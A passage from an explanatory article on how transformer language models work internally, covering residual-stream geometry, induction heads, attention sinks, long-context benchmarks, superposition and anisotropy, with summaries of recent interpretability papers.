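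The team also copied a word's vector from one sentence into the other at a chosen layer. For words with unrelated meanings, copying at a middle layer made 66% to 79% of the ten most likely next tokens match those for the sentence the vector came from. Copying at a late layer raised this to 95% to 97%, which is almost guaranteed because the model computes its prediction from that vector. The middle-layer result is more informative because it shows that the word's own vector already contains much of what distinguishes the two predictions by that point.

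### Giving familiar words new neighbours

The senses in those tests all come from training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether a prompt alone can give words new relations. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt was a random walk across the grid, written as a long list of words with no mention of the grid itself. Each word in the list was next to the previous one on the grid.

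The researchers averaged each word's recent vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out, to plot the averages in two dimensions. At layer 26, once the prompt was long enough, the 16 words formed a recognisable grid. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions in the prompt's ring.

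One set of vectors can hold both the old relations between words and new ones given in the context. In an experiment that put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions still showed the normal weekly circle, while the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth directions. With enough context, the model still followed the new order.

To measure the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words, a quantity called the Dirichlet energy. It reached its lowest point shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. They concluded that the new arrangement enables the model to make these predictions.

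A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes a simpler mechanism. The model might just look up a word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbour of the current one, so it is a valid prediction. Two kinds of attention head do this together. Previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next, and induction heads use that information to find what came after earlier occurrences of the current word.

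In the reply's experiments, the model normally assigned about 90% of the probability to valid next words. Switching off 32 random heads lowered this to about 85%. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered it to about 40%, but the grid remained. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered the probability to about 30% and disrupted the grid.

The reply also shows how the grid could be a by-product. If previous-token heads mix each word's vector with the one before, then over a long walk each vector picks up an average of its neighbours. Adding the average of its grid neighbours to each of 16 random vectors was enough to produce a clear grid in the plot. But this doesn't explain why the grid appears so late in the prompt, even though previous-token heads are active from the start. Park and colleagues also report, from a preliminary test, that changing the vectors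 along the plotted directions affected the model's accuracy.

Another way to test this is to give the model a task that needs the grid. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the rearrangement in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2. They then added examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked for a new pair. The models reached about 40% accuracy at best on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some exceeded 75%, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The models struggled even to name a valid next word when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer.

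These results support the claim that context can rearrange the space, even when that conflicts with associations from training. They are much weaker evidence that the model computes with the new arrangement. Here at least, the map in the vectors seems mostly to reflect which words appeared side by side in the model's input.

### The route to the final vector

In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) ran 1,024 passages of 256 tokens each through six open models and recorded the vector at the last position after every layer. They then measured how close each vector was to the final-layer vector for the same passage and to those for the other 1,023 passages.

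In all six models, from the first layer onwards, the vector was on average closer to its own final state than to a typical alternative. But many individual alternatives were closer to the vector than its final state was. In five of the models, hundreds of alternatives were closer by straight-line distance through much of the model's depth.

Part of the early preference comes from the last token, which resembles its own later versions. The researchers therefore compared passages that ended in the same token. After the first layer of the smallest Qwen model, 36% of the final states from these other passages were closer to the vector than its own final state was, compared with 6% for passages ending in other tokens. The average preference shrank but didn't disappear, so the wider context probably contributes from the start.

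The number of competitors generally falls from layer to layer, but new ones also enter when closeness is measured by cosine. The researchers prove that none can enter if a vector moves straight towards its final state, so at least some of the paths must bend. A passage that seemed ruled out at one layer can become a competitor again at the next.

Measuring only distance can also hide progress, because a vector can turn toward the final vector without getting closer to it. Suppose the final vector has length 1. An earlier vector of length 0.4 whose cosine with it is 0.2 lies at distance 1 from it, and so does one of length 0.8 whose cosine is 0.4. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the distance to the final vector barely changed while the vectors turned toward it.

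### Most of the vector is about something else

The softmax depends only on differences between scores. In the river example, "bank" also attended to itself, which added 0.45 to both scores and left the odds unchanged, so the whole shift to 71:29 came from "river". With 20 serious candidates for the next token, 19 directions determine the odds among them. The other 4,077 directions in a 4,096-entry vector affect those odds only slightly, through normalisation.

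In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) looked for this imbalance in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda started from the unembedding vector of the token each model predicted, then added the directions in which the vectors for different prompts varied most. Guda counted these directions with the participation ratio, which is 4 if the variation is spread equally over four directions, but only about 1.2 if there are two directions and one has nine times the variation of the other.

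For prompts with a one-token answer, the part of the vector nearest the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions in the ten instruction-tuned models, whose vectors have between 2,880 and 8,192 entries. Wider models didn't use more dimensions. But with story openings, where many continuations make sense, the first group of directions alone rose from about 4 effective dimensions to about 14.

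These figures don't set a limit on what a model can use for prediction. Guda chose the extra directions because prompts differed along them, not because they had the largest effect on the output. The one-token set contained only 14 questions, each worded 16 ways, so its vectors had relatively few ways to differ.

The rest of the vector still matters. When Guda scrambled its direction in an early layer but kept its length, only 6% of the models' texts stayed the same, compared with 39% when Guda halved its length and kept its direction. Most of the altered texts were coherent but continued differently. This part contains nearly all the dimensions, so scrambling it disturbs the vector far more than scrambling a handful of directions near the prediction.

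Guda also scrambled the smaller groups of directions the whole time the model was writing a text. Scrambling the group along which prompts varied most changed the first token in 64% of texts. Scrambling the next group changed the first token in only 28%, and on average the text diverged between four and five tokens later than with the first group. Some of the information in the vector evidently matters more for later words than for the next one.

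The vector at "bank" can hold more than a prediction of the next token, for two reasons that follow from the transformer's design. First, later layers need intermediate results to work with, such as "spider" on the way to "eight". Second, attention heads at later positions also use this vector, so training adjusts what it holds according to how well the model predicts the tokens that follow those positions too. The vector can therefore carry information that doesn't affect whether "flooded" comes next but helps the model choose a word several sentences later.

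## What do attention heads pick out, and how much of a long text do they use?

Later attention heads can use the information in the vector at "bank" only if they give that position some weight. Researchers record a trained head's attention weights on many texts to see what it picks out. They test whether that matters by switching the head off and seeing what changes.

### Copying what came next last time

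The best-known pattern pairs a previous-token head with an induction head in a later layer, as in the word-grid experiment. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and then "Ada" again a page later, and each name is a single token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Lovelace" attends to the position just before it and adds a record of "Ada" to the vector at "Lovelace".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" produces a query that matches keys containing a record of "Ada". The key at "Lovelace" does, so "Lovelace" gets most of the weight.
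3. The induction head copies the identity of "Lovelace" to the second "Ada", which raises the score for "Lovelace" as the next token.

The second head depends on the first because the embedding of "Lovelace" contains nothing about the word before it. The same pair of heads works for any repeated sequence, including names that never appeared in the training data.

A model might also predict "Lovelace" because the full name was common in its training data, so researchers test for induction heads with meaningless lists. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a prompt that lists 1,000 common tokens and then repeats the list. A head's induction score is the average attention weight that tokens in the second copy give to the token that followed their first occurrence. In "A B C A B C", the second "A" should attend to the first "B". *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight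 small models and found top scores from 0.87 to 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without a change to its weights. Part of their evidence was that the heads formed in a short stretch early in training, just as the models became better at using earlier text. The researchers had strong causal evidence for small models without MLP layers, but mostly correlational evidence for larger ones.

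Later experiments switched off induction heads in models with MLP layers. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that switching off more than three induction heads stopped a model from detecting the test patterns.

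Copying doesn't depend on attention alone, however. When *Reading Without a Reader* switched off the best induction head in its smallest model, a measure of copying fell by 1.41. Switching off the MLP layer in the same block lowered it by 2.16, though this isn't a fair comparison because an MLP layer is far bigger than one head.

Learning a task from a few examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short", depends more on another type, function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that switching these off harmed few-shot learning and predictions early in a text more than switching off induction heads did. The harm from switching off induction heads kept growing further into the text, probably because a longer text contains more earlier matches to copy from.

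### Completing a sentence with the right name

"John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Induction alone would go wrong here, because the last time "to" appeared, "the" came next. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 heads, gets the name right. In outline:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or, through induction, to the word after it. They record that this name has occurred before.
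2. At the final "to", other heads read that record and change the vector there, so that the queries of later heads match "John" less well.
3. Name-mover heads at "to" attend to the names in the sentence. With "John" suppressed, most of their weight goes to "Mary", which they copy into the prediction.

The circuit detects which name occurs twice and eliminates it. Neither step requires any representation of giving or of drinks, so a correct answer that seems to show understanding of the scene can come from a much simpler rule.

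Wang and colleagues also found that when they switched off the name movers, other heads that had contributed little took over much of the copying. So a head may be doing a job in the intact model even if switching it off has only a small effect.

### Where heads put weight they don't need

Researchers found these circuits with prompts built to expose them. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) instead recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention weight went to attention sinks, tokens that receive heavy weight but supply almost no information.

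Sinks exist because the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something. In the "river bank" example, "the" had a score of 0 and a value of (0, 0). If its score were 6, it would get 98% of the weight, and the head would add only about (0.03, 0.01) to "bank" instead of (1.34, 0.45). A head with such a sink adds almost nothing unless another token scores high enough to take much of the weight. The first token of a text is a convenient sink in a decoder because every later position can attend to it.

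To test whether heads read information from sinks, Oskin spread the sinks' attention weight evenly over the last 64 tokens instead. In the layers tested, this damaged the model's predictions more than switching off the head, so the sink seems to keep the head from making unwanted additions to the vector. However, the 60% figure depends on a broad definition of a sink that includes every newline and the first 64 positions of each passage.

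Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found that attention in BERT's last layers concentrates on full stops and commas (*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*). This attention can be useful, since a full stop's vector can also collect information about the sentence before it.

### A census of the rest

With the sinks removed, Oskin sorted the remaining weight by the kind of token it went to:

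| Target | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| The token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Tokens 2 to 64 positions back | 37.2% |
| Content words 65 or more positions back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more positions back | 17.3% |
| Induction targets | 3.4% |
| Earlier copies of the same token, or the token before them | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, and matching quotes or brackets | 5.8% |

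More than half of the attention weight falls within 64 tokens of the current one. Distant articles, commas and other function words seem to act as weaker sinks, because the heads that attend to them most contribute almost nothing to predicting the next word. Hardly any head attends to only one kind of target. The median head puts only 23% of its non-sink weight on the kind it attends to most, so a name like "induction head" describes a tendency.

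Induction targets, the tokens that follow an earlier match of the current text, receive a small share of attention, but they receive much more than is usual for their distance when a longer phrase repeats. They drew 1.7 times the usual attention after a one-token match, 3.8 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens.

Some heads also select what to copy based on something other than repeated phrases. Oskin picked out 16 heads that read distant content and used them in a forecasting rule. The rule finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that these heads attend to and predicts the token that followed it. Adding this rule to a forecast based on word counts raised the forecast's agreement with the model's predictions by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 points when the rule used the most recent occurrence instead.

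In one novel, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant" by attending to "said my convict to the sergeant" hundreds of tokens earlier. The two phrases share little wording just before the copied word, but they concern the same person. One would expect such a match if the vectors represent who or what a passage is about. The evidence is only correlational, because Oskin didn't switch off any of these heads.

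### What depends on the particular text

A head might attend from one word to another only because it usually does so, whatever the text. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) separated this usual behavior from computation specific to the text. For each head, they averaged the weight that each common token gives to every other and the value that each token passes on. They used these averages to predict the head's output on a new text from the tokens it contains, ignoring their order. The difference between the predicted and actual output measures the head's context-specific computation.

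The researchers then replaced the heads' outputs with these predictions in versions of Pythia, a family of open research models, saved at different stages of training. For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement did not affect how well the models predicted text, although they had already learned a great deal. After step 128 it began to make them worse at predicting text, and the effect grew sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. The timing was the same in models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

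By the end of training, the larger models were better than the smaller ones, but with the replacement they were all about equally good. Larger models therefore seem to do better largely because of their context-specific processing. The replacement covered only the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up 65% of the positions in the text.

In GPT-2, the replacement cut the probability of the correct next token to roughly a tenth on ordinary web text and to about a ten-thousandth on prompts that required induction. It did no harm on random tokens, where context can't help. When Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how far they departed from their usual behavior, the top twenty included three of the four induction heads in the John and Mary circuit and five of its eleven name movers. Other heads in the top twenty carried information about position, so a large departure doesn't by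 itself show that a head is copying or learning from the prompt.

### Which words give information and which receive it

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that information tends to flow from words like "Newton", which identifies a particular person, to words like "he", which could refer to almost anyone. They defined a word's information as how far it moved the model's answer from the average answer, and measured this by putting 800 words into 150 questions, such as one asking for the word's gender.

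They then put each word into the same 128 sentence templates. The vectors of low-information words varied more from sentence to sentence, which suggests that they absorb more from their surroundings. High-information words also matched the directions that heads use for keys and values more strongly, so they are better suited to supplying information. The pattern held across ten models, but it is only an average. In a decoder, information can still flow only to later words.

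Information also flows selectively between words. Cho and colleagues ran the model on a name or noun followed by a pronoun, then copied the pronoun's vector into other prompts to see how much the earlier word had changed the vector's effect. Men's names changed the effect of "he" more than that of "she", and nouns for people changed the effect of "who" more than that of "which".

One head in Llama 3.2-1B uses context to distinguish between senses of a word, as in the "river bank" example. At "pumpkin", it attends to an earlier "Halloween" and copies related information, which shifts the representation of "pumpkin" away from the vegetable and towards the decoration. Removing one component of the head's query-key matrix weakened this attention. Another component of the same head responds to phrases about where someone comes from, which fits Oskin's finding that most heads have mixed roles.

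### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

*Attention Is Not Explanation* (Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, 2019) challenged the common practice of presenting a chart of attention weights as the reason for a model's answer. Jain and Wallace studied recurrent text classifiers with an attention layer. The weights often didn't match other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. For many texts, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that if several sets of weights lead to the same answer, no single set can be the explanation for it.

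Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, after training, so there was no reason to think a trained model would ever produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different weights, and found these alternatives harder to obtain and less useful for identifying the words that mattered. They also pointed out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. On some datasets, equal weights for every word worked about as well as learned ones, so attention explained little there.

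The way attention is computed partly supports both sides. If two tokens have nearly the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the head's output, so a model can give the same answer with very different attention weights. But when the value vectors differ, the weights do determine what the head outputs. Attention sinks are another reason not to rely on a chart of a language model's weights alone, since a token with 98% of the weight may contribute almost nothing to the output.

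Interventions avoid this problem by testing what a head's attention does. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long document, next to a name and among three similar decoys, and asked Mistral-7B for the code that went with the name. A mask controlled which positions in the question could attend to the passage. The model answered correctly 75 times out of 81 when the passage became visible just before the name in the question, but never when it became visible just after. The crucial attention happens at the name, several tokens before the model writes any digits, so a chart of the weights at the answer would not show it.

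### Accepting a long text and using it

In tests from 2023 and 2024, models used information in the middle of a prompt less reliably than information at either end, a problem known as "lost in the middle". *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models tested on RULER, a benchmark from 2024, could use no more than half of the context length their developers advertised. Those models are now obsolete. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 accept up to a million tokens, and finding a fact in a long prompt is nearly solved for the leading commercial models.

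Models that can find a fact in a long text can still do badly at tasks that require more than that. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on twelve tasks. In one, based on the game of balls under cups, the model reads a long list of swaps at 100 tables and then has to say where the balls on one table are. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models of mid-2026 were nearly perfect at recall, but on the cup game and two similar tasks they often did no better than simple guesses, such as naming cups at random.

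The difference makes sense given how attention works. To recall a fact, a model needs to find one passage and copy from it. In the cup game, the effect of each swap depends on all the earlier swaps at that table, and a model has only a fixed number of layers to work through them before it must write something down. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the task with code. A short program would solve the game easily, so the scores don't show what an AI agent with ordinary tools can do. Models that reason in writing could use about 16,000 tokens, and in tests on open models, doubling this to 32,000 brought no further improvement.

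The other six tasks involve learning a pattern, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a record of past games. Longer prompts contain more examples, which should make this easier. Some models improved at first, but most then got worse. Across the whole benchmark, some open models lost as much as 80% of their score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

How widely the relevant information is spread through a text also matters. Qin and colleagues gave four models 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. On a typical question, the passages needed for the answer made up only 0.66% of the text. When those passages were close together, moving to a longer text within the same task lowered the expected score by 1.1 percentage points. When they were scattered, it lowered the score by 2.0 points. Qin and colleagues call this a sharp decline, but the two drops differ by less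 than one point. Having to use more of the text, or to take more steps that depend on one another, lowered scores by about as much as extra length did.

Tests with artificial text can be much harder. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked models to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order among about 128,000 tokens of random strings. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic tasks, but scored much lower on harder versions, such as those with decoys that had only one pair of words out of order. In a simpler task, where words had to contain certain letters, only one sequence matched, but most models were less accurate when asked for every match instead of any one, though Opus 4.6 was more accurate.

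### Finding a passage by its meaning

If heads match queries with keys by meaning, a question about "the pet" should find a distant passage about "the cat". Oskin tested this by hiding codes in documents and asking for them either by the exact word beside the code or by a description with no content words in common:

| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
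| Description, 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, far back | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Exact word, far back | 89% | 94% | 94% |

At short range, all three models could match a description to the thing described. At long range, about 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models, they needed the word itself.

The exact position of a distant passage hardly matters for this kind of lookup. Oskin gave every distant key in Mistral the same position, and the model still found every code. The order of words within a passage survives because earlier layers have recorded it in the passage's vectors. But moving a passage closer in this way didn't help the model find a code by description, even with only three competing passages. It found the code by description in one of 25 cases, compared with 24 by its exact word.

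These three models date from 2023 and 2024. When the two smaller ones were allowed to write down what the description referred to first, their success at long range rose from 11% to 69% and from 16% to 75%, because they could then search for the word they had written. Newer models that reason in writing before answering can do the same, so they may find a distant passage by its meaning even if their attention still depends on an exact word.

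## What does it mean that the space is high-dimensional?

The vectors in the river example had two dimensions, while those in Kimi K3's residual stream have 7,168. Each dimension is one number in the vector. Unlike Osgood's rating scales, a dimension doesn't have to match any single attribute.

### Turning the axes

On the rating scales, the limousine was (4, 3), the piano (3, 4) and the pebble (−4, 3). If you turn all three arrows clockwise by about 37 degrees, they become (5, 0), (4.8, 1.4) and (−1.4, 4.8). Every arrow still has length 5, and the dot products are still 24, −7 and 0, so the distances and angles are unchanged. But the first number, which used to measure size, is now 0.8 × size + 0.6 × polish, a mixture with no common name. Someone who knew only the distances and angles couldn't tell which version used the original scales.

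If you rotate every vector in a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weights to match, the model makes the same predictions. Guda notes that the residual stream has no preferred rotation before training, although training makes some axes behave differently from the rest.

### Almost every pair of directions is nearly perpendicular

If you pick two directions at random on a flat sheet of paper, every angle between them from 0 to 180 degrees is equally likely. In three dimensions, if the first direction points from the center of a globe to the North Pole, the second is more likely to point near the equator than near either pole, because there is more surface there. Angles therefore cluster around 90 degrees, and they cluster more tightly with each added dimension.

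We can calculate how tightly the cosines cluster around 0 by rotating the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and every entry has the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. Since the cosine has a mean of 0, its standard deviation is 1/√d.

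| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Middle 95% of angles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 18° to 162° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 79° to 101° |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 86° to 94° |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 88° to 92° |

In a high-dimensional space, even a huge collection of random directions contains no close pairs. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived how small the smallest angle among n random directions in d dimensions tends to be. When d is large, the cosine of that angle is roughly √(4 ln n ÷ d), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions this gives 0.116, and correction terms lower it to about 0.11. The closest of the roughly 500 billion pairs is therefore still about 84 degrees apart.

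Because the number of directions, n, appears only inside a logarithm, allowing slightly larger cosines between directions greatly increases how many can fit. If cosines of up to 0.2 are acceptable, 4,096 dimensions can fit roughly 10¹⁸ random directions.

### What closeness tells you

In a high-dimensional space, two vectors can count as close even when the angle between them is large. *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space* points out that even an angle of 80 degrees is rare enough to deserve attention. Its cosine is only 0.17, but in 1,000 dimensions that is more than five standard deviations from zero, the average for random vectors.

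Two words can also be close to a third without being close to each other. The paper's example is "glass", which is related to both "gin" and "silicate", though these have little to do with each other. Suppose "gin" is (1, 0), "silicate" is (0, 1) and "glass" is (1, 1), with zeros in thousands of other dimensions. "Glass" is 45 degrees from each, much closer than two random directions would almost certainly be in that many dimensions, yet "gin" and "silicate" are perpendicular. A search that moves from neighbour to neighbour can therefore soon reach words unrelated to the first.

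Averages can also be misleading. The average of 100 mutually perpendicular arrows of length 1 has length 0.1, and its cosine with each arrow is only 0.1. Real word vectors overlap more than this, so the average of "tea", "cocoa" and "espresso" may well be close to other hot drinks. The paper is more doubtful about averaging the different things associated with *fika*, the Swedish coffee break, such as drinking, cups and cinnamon buns. It also denies that the average of all the colour words represents colourfulness.

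The paper gives a similar reason for doubting global structure. "Boat" should be near "ship" and "spruce" near "oak" in a space built from almost any large collection of text. But few texts connect shipping with trees, so not much determines how far apart the two groups are.

### Fitting in more features than dimensions

A model has to represent many properties of a text, such as its language, its topic and who is speaking, and there are probably far more of these properties, or features, than the model has dimensions. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent features as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This can work if only a few features are active in any one text.

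Three features can share a plane if their arrows are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. When only the first is active, the dot products with the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero would turn these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are active together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their true strength.

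Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that the model *represents* features linearly. Each feature i has a vector a_i, and the model's vector is their sum, weighted by how strongly each feature is present:

x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m

The second claim is that the next layer can *read* features linearly. For each feature, there must be a probe vector b_i whose dot product with x equals z_i to within a small error ε. Attention heads and neurons start by taking dot products, so they can use such a feature directly.

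A feature's own vector isn't always the best probe for it. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat then gives (1.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the "cat" vector is 1.6 instead of the correct 1, because "happy" adds 0.6 of interference. The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to "happy", so it gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. In two dimensions, this works perfectly for only two features. With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable.

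How many dimensions are enough depends on the method of reading. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once:

| Reading method | Number of dimensions, up to a constant | m = 1 million, k = 10 | m = 1 million, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method: enough | k log(m/k) | 115 | 921 |
| Linear: at least | (k² ÷ log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear: enough | k² log m | 1,382 | 138,155 |

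The number of dimensions needs to grow only roughly in proportion to the number of active features if any method of reading them is allowed, but almost with the square of that number if the reading must be linear. These growth rates leave out unknown constants, which also depend on the permitted error, so they can't be used to calculate how wide a real model must be.

The first row comes from 2006 work on compressed sensing. Its reading method searches all the combinations of features that could have produced the vector and picks the one with the smallest total strength, which a single dot product can't do. Garg and colleagues proved the two linear bounds and showed that adding a cut-off like a neuron's doesn't help much.

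The required dimension d grows with the square of k, the number of active features, because their interference adds up. If no two feature vectors have a cosine above μ, k active features can distort a reading by up to about kμ, so keeping the error below ε requires μ to be below ε/k. Random directions meet that condition once d is around (log m) ÷ μ², which is k² (log m) ÷ ε².

Superposition therefore limits the number of features that can be active at once much more than the total number the model can store. Increasing the total, m, from a million to a trillion only doubles k² log m, whereas doubling the number of active features, k, quadruples it. Cosines between a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions reach 0.11, so an error below 0.5 is guaranteed only for up to about four active features.

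That guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up. Interference from random directions mostly cancels out. With k active features in d dimensions, its typical size is √(k/d), which is only about 0.16 for 100 features in 4,096 dimensions. A model that can tolerate occasional mistakes could therefore use far more features at once than the guarantee covers.

Garg and colleagues also show that features don't need perpendicular vectors. In their example, every feature vector contains the same large extra vector, so they all point in nearly the same direction, yet linear probes still read every feature accurately. This arrangement is impossible if all the feature and probe vectors must have lengths close to 1. These results all concern what is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use superposition.

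### Real vectors crowd together

The vectors in trained models often share a large common part. If their directions were random, the average cosine between them would be 0. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports this average for random pairs of internal vectors from text in ten languages. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in the six representative models listed, out of 21 tested. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy and describe the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

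Some models are less crowded. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) compared the vectors at the ends of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and found an average cosine of about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B but about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The embeddings that models look up before processing any context also vary. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that, among six large models, GPT-OSS-120B has embeddings about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most crowded model.

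Cosine similarities aren't directly comparable across models. A value of 0.9 would be far above average in Llama-3.1-8B but below average in Qwen3-8B, where Holmström and colleagues found an average of 0.99.

Vectors with high cosines can still contain a lot of information, because a large shared number, like the extra 10 in both copies of "bank", raises the cosine without removing the differences. Subtracting the average vector makes those differences visible in the cosine again.

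Vectors can also point in roughly the same direction and still vary in many others. Holmström and colleagues counted how many directions were needed to account for 98% of the variation. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both had an average cosine of 0.99, but two directions were enough for Qwen3-8B, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477.

The directions with the most variation are not always the most informative. Holmström and colleagues found that information about which language a text is in lay largely outside them. On a measure of how far languages share a space that used only these directions, XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, got the same near-zero score as the mostly English OPT-6.7B. XGLM scored much higher on a measure based on each vector's five nearest neighbours in the full space. Across the 21 models, that measure also best predicted how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages.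 This fits the advice in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space* to trust local neighbourhoods.

### A few enormous numbers

Much of the uneven variation comes from a few coordinates. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found "massive activations" in 20 of 24 open models. These are numbers above 100 that are also more than 1,000 times the median size in the same vector. In Qwen3-8B, one number reached 17,664 in a vector whose median was 3.14.

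*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these numbers as concentrated at a single token position and nearly the same whatever the text. They therefore carry little information about meaning, but removing them can make a model worse. One likely reason is that they help create the attention sinks described earlier. Suppose the other 4,095 numbers in that Qwen3-8B vector are all about 3. Normalisation divides every number by the root mean square, about 276, which leaves one number at 64 and the rest near 0.01. The next layer therefore receives almost the same input whatever else the vector contained. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this near-constant input is what lets attention sinks form.

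The size of the largest activations depends heavily on the model family. Gemma-3-27B reached 696,320, while four Qwen3.5 models peaked between about 120 and 960, and three of those four did not meet the criterion for massive activations. Making a model large therefore does not always produce an enormous coordinate.

These coordinates can also make a space seem to have very few dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with huge values in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, only one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variation in those layers. In Llama-3-8B, whose values reach only 30 to 40, it takes hundreds of directions to account for as much.

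### When cosine similarity works

Cosine similarity multiplies matching entries, so one huge entry can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested how much this matters for comparing sentences, using 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs labeled for properties such as similarity of meaning. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, a single coordinate held 41% of the variation, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

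Across the nine crowded models, the rank correlation between cosine and the labels was 0.324, where 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing the order of the coordinates instead of their values raised the correlation by 0.053, because a very large coordinate then counts only as the highest-ranked one. Removing the ten directions with the most variation raised cosine's correlation to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely changed the advantage of other measures over cosine, so the dominant directions seem to be the problem.

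For the ten models with well-spread vectors, cosine scored 0.602, and no other simple measure did noticeably better. Removing the top ten directions slightly lowered the score because those directions contained useful information. Most of the ten models had been trained specifically to compare sentences, which probably explains why the crowded models still scored much lower after the repair.

Crowding isn't purely a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work showing that a perfectly even spread of vectors can be incompatible with clusters. If the vectors for "die" form three groups, one for each sense, they can't also fill the space evenly.

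### How many dimensions do the vectors need?

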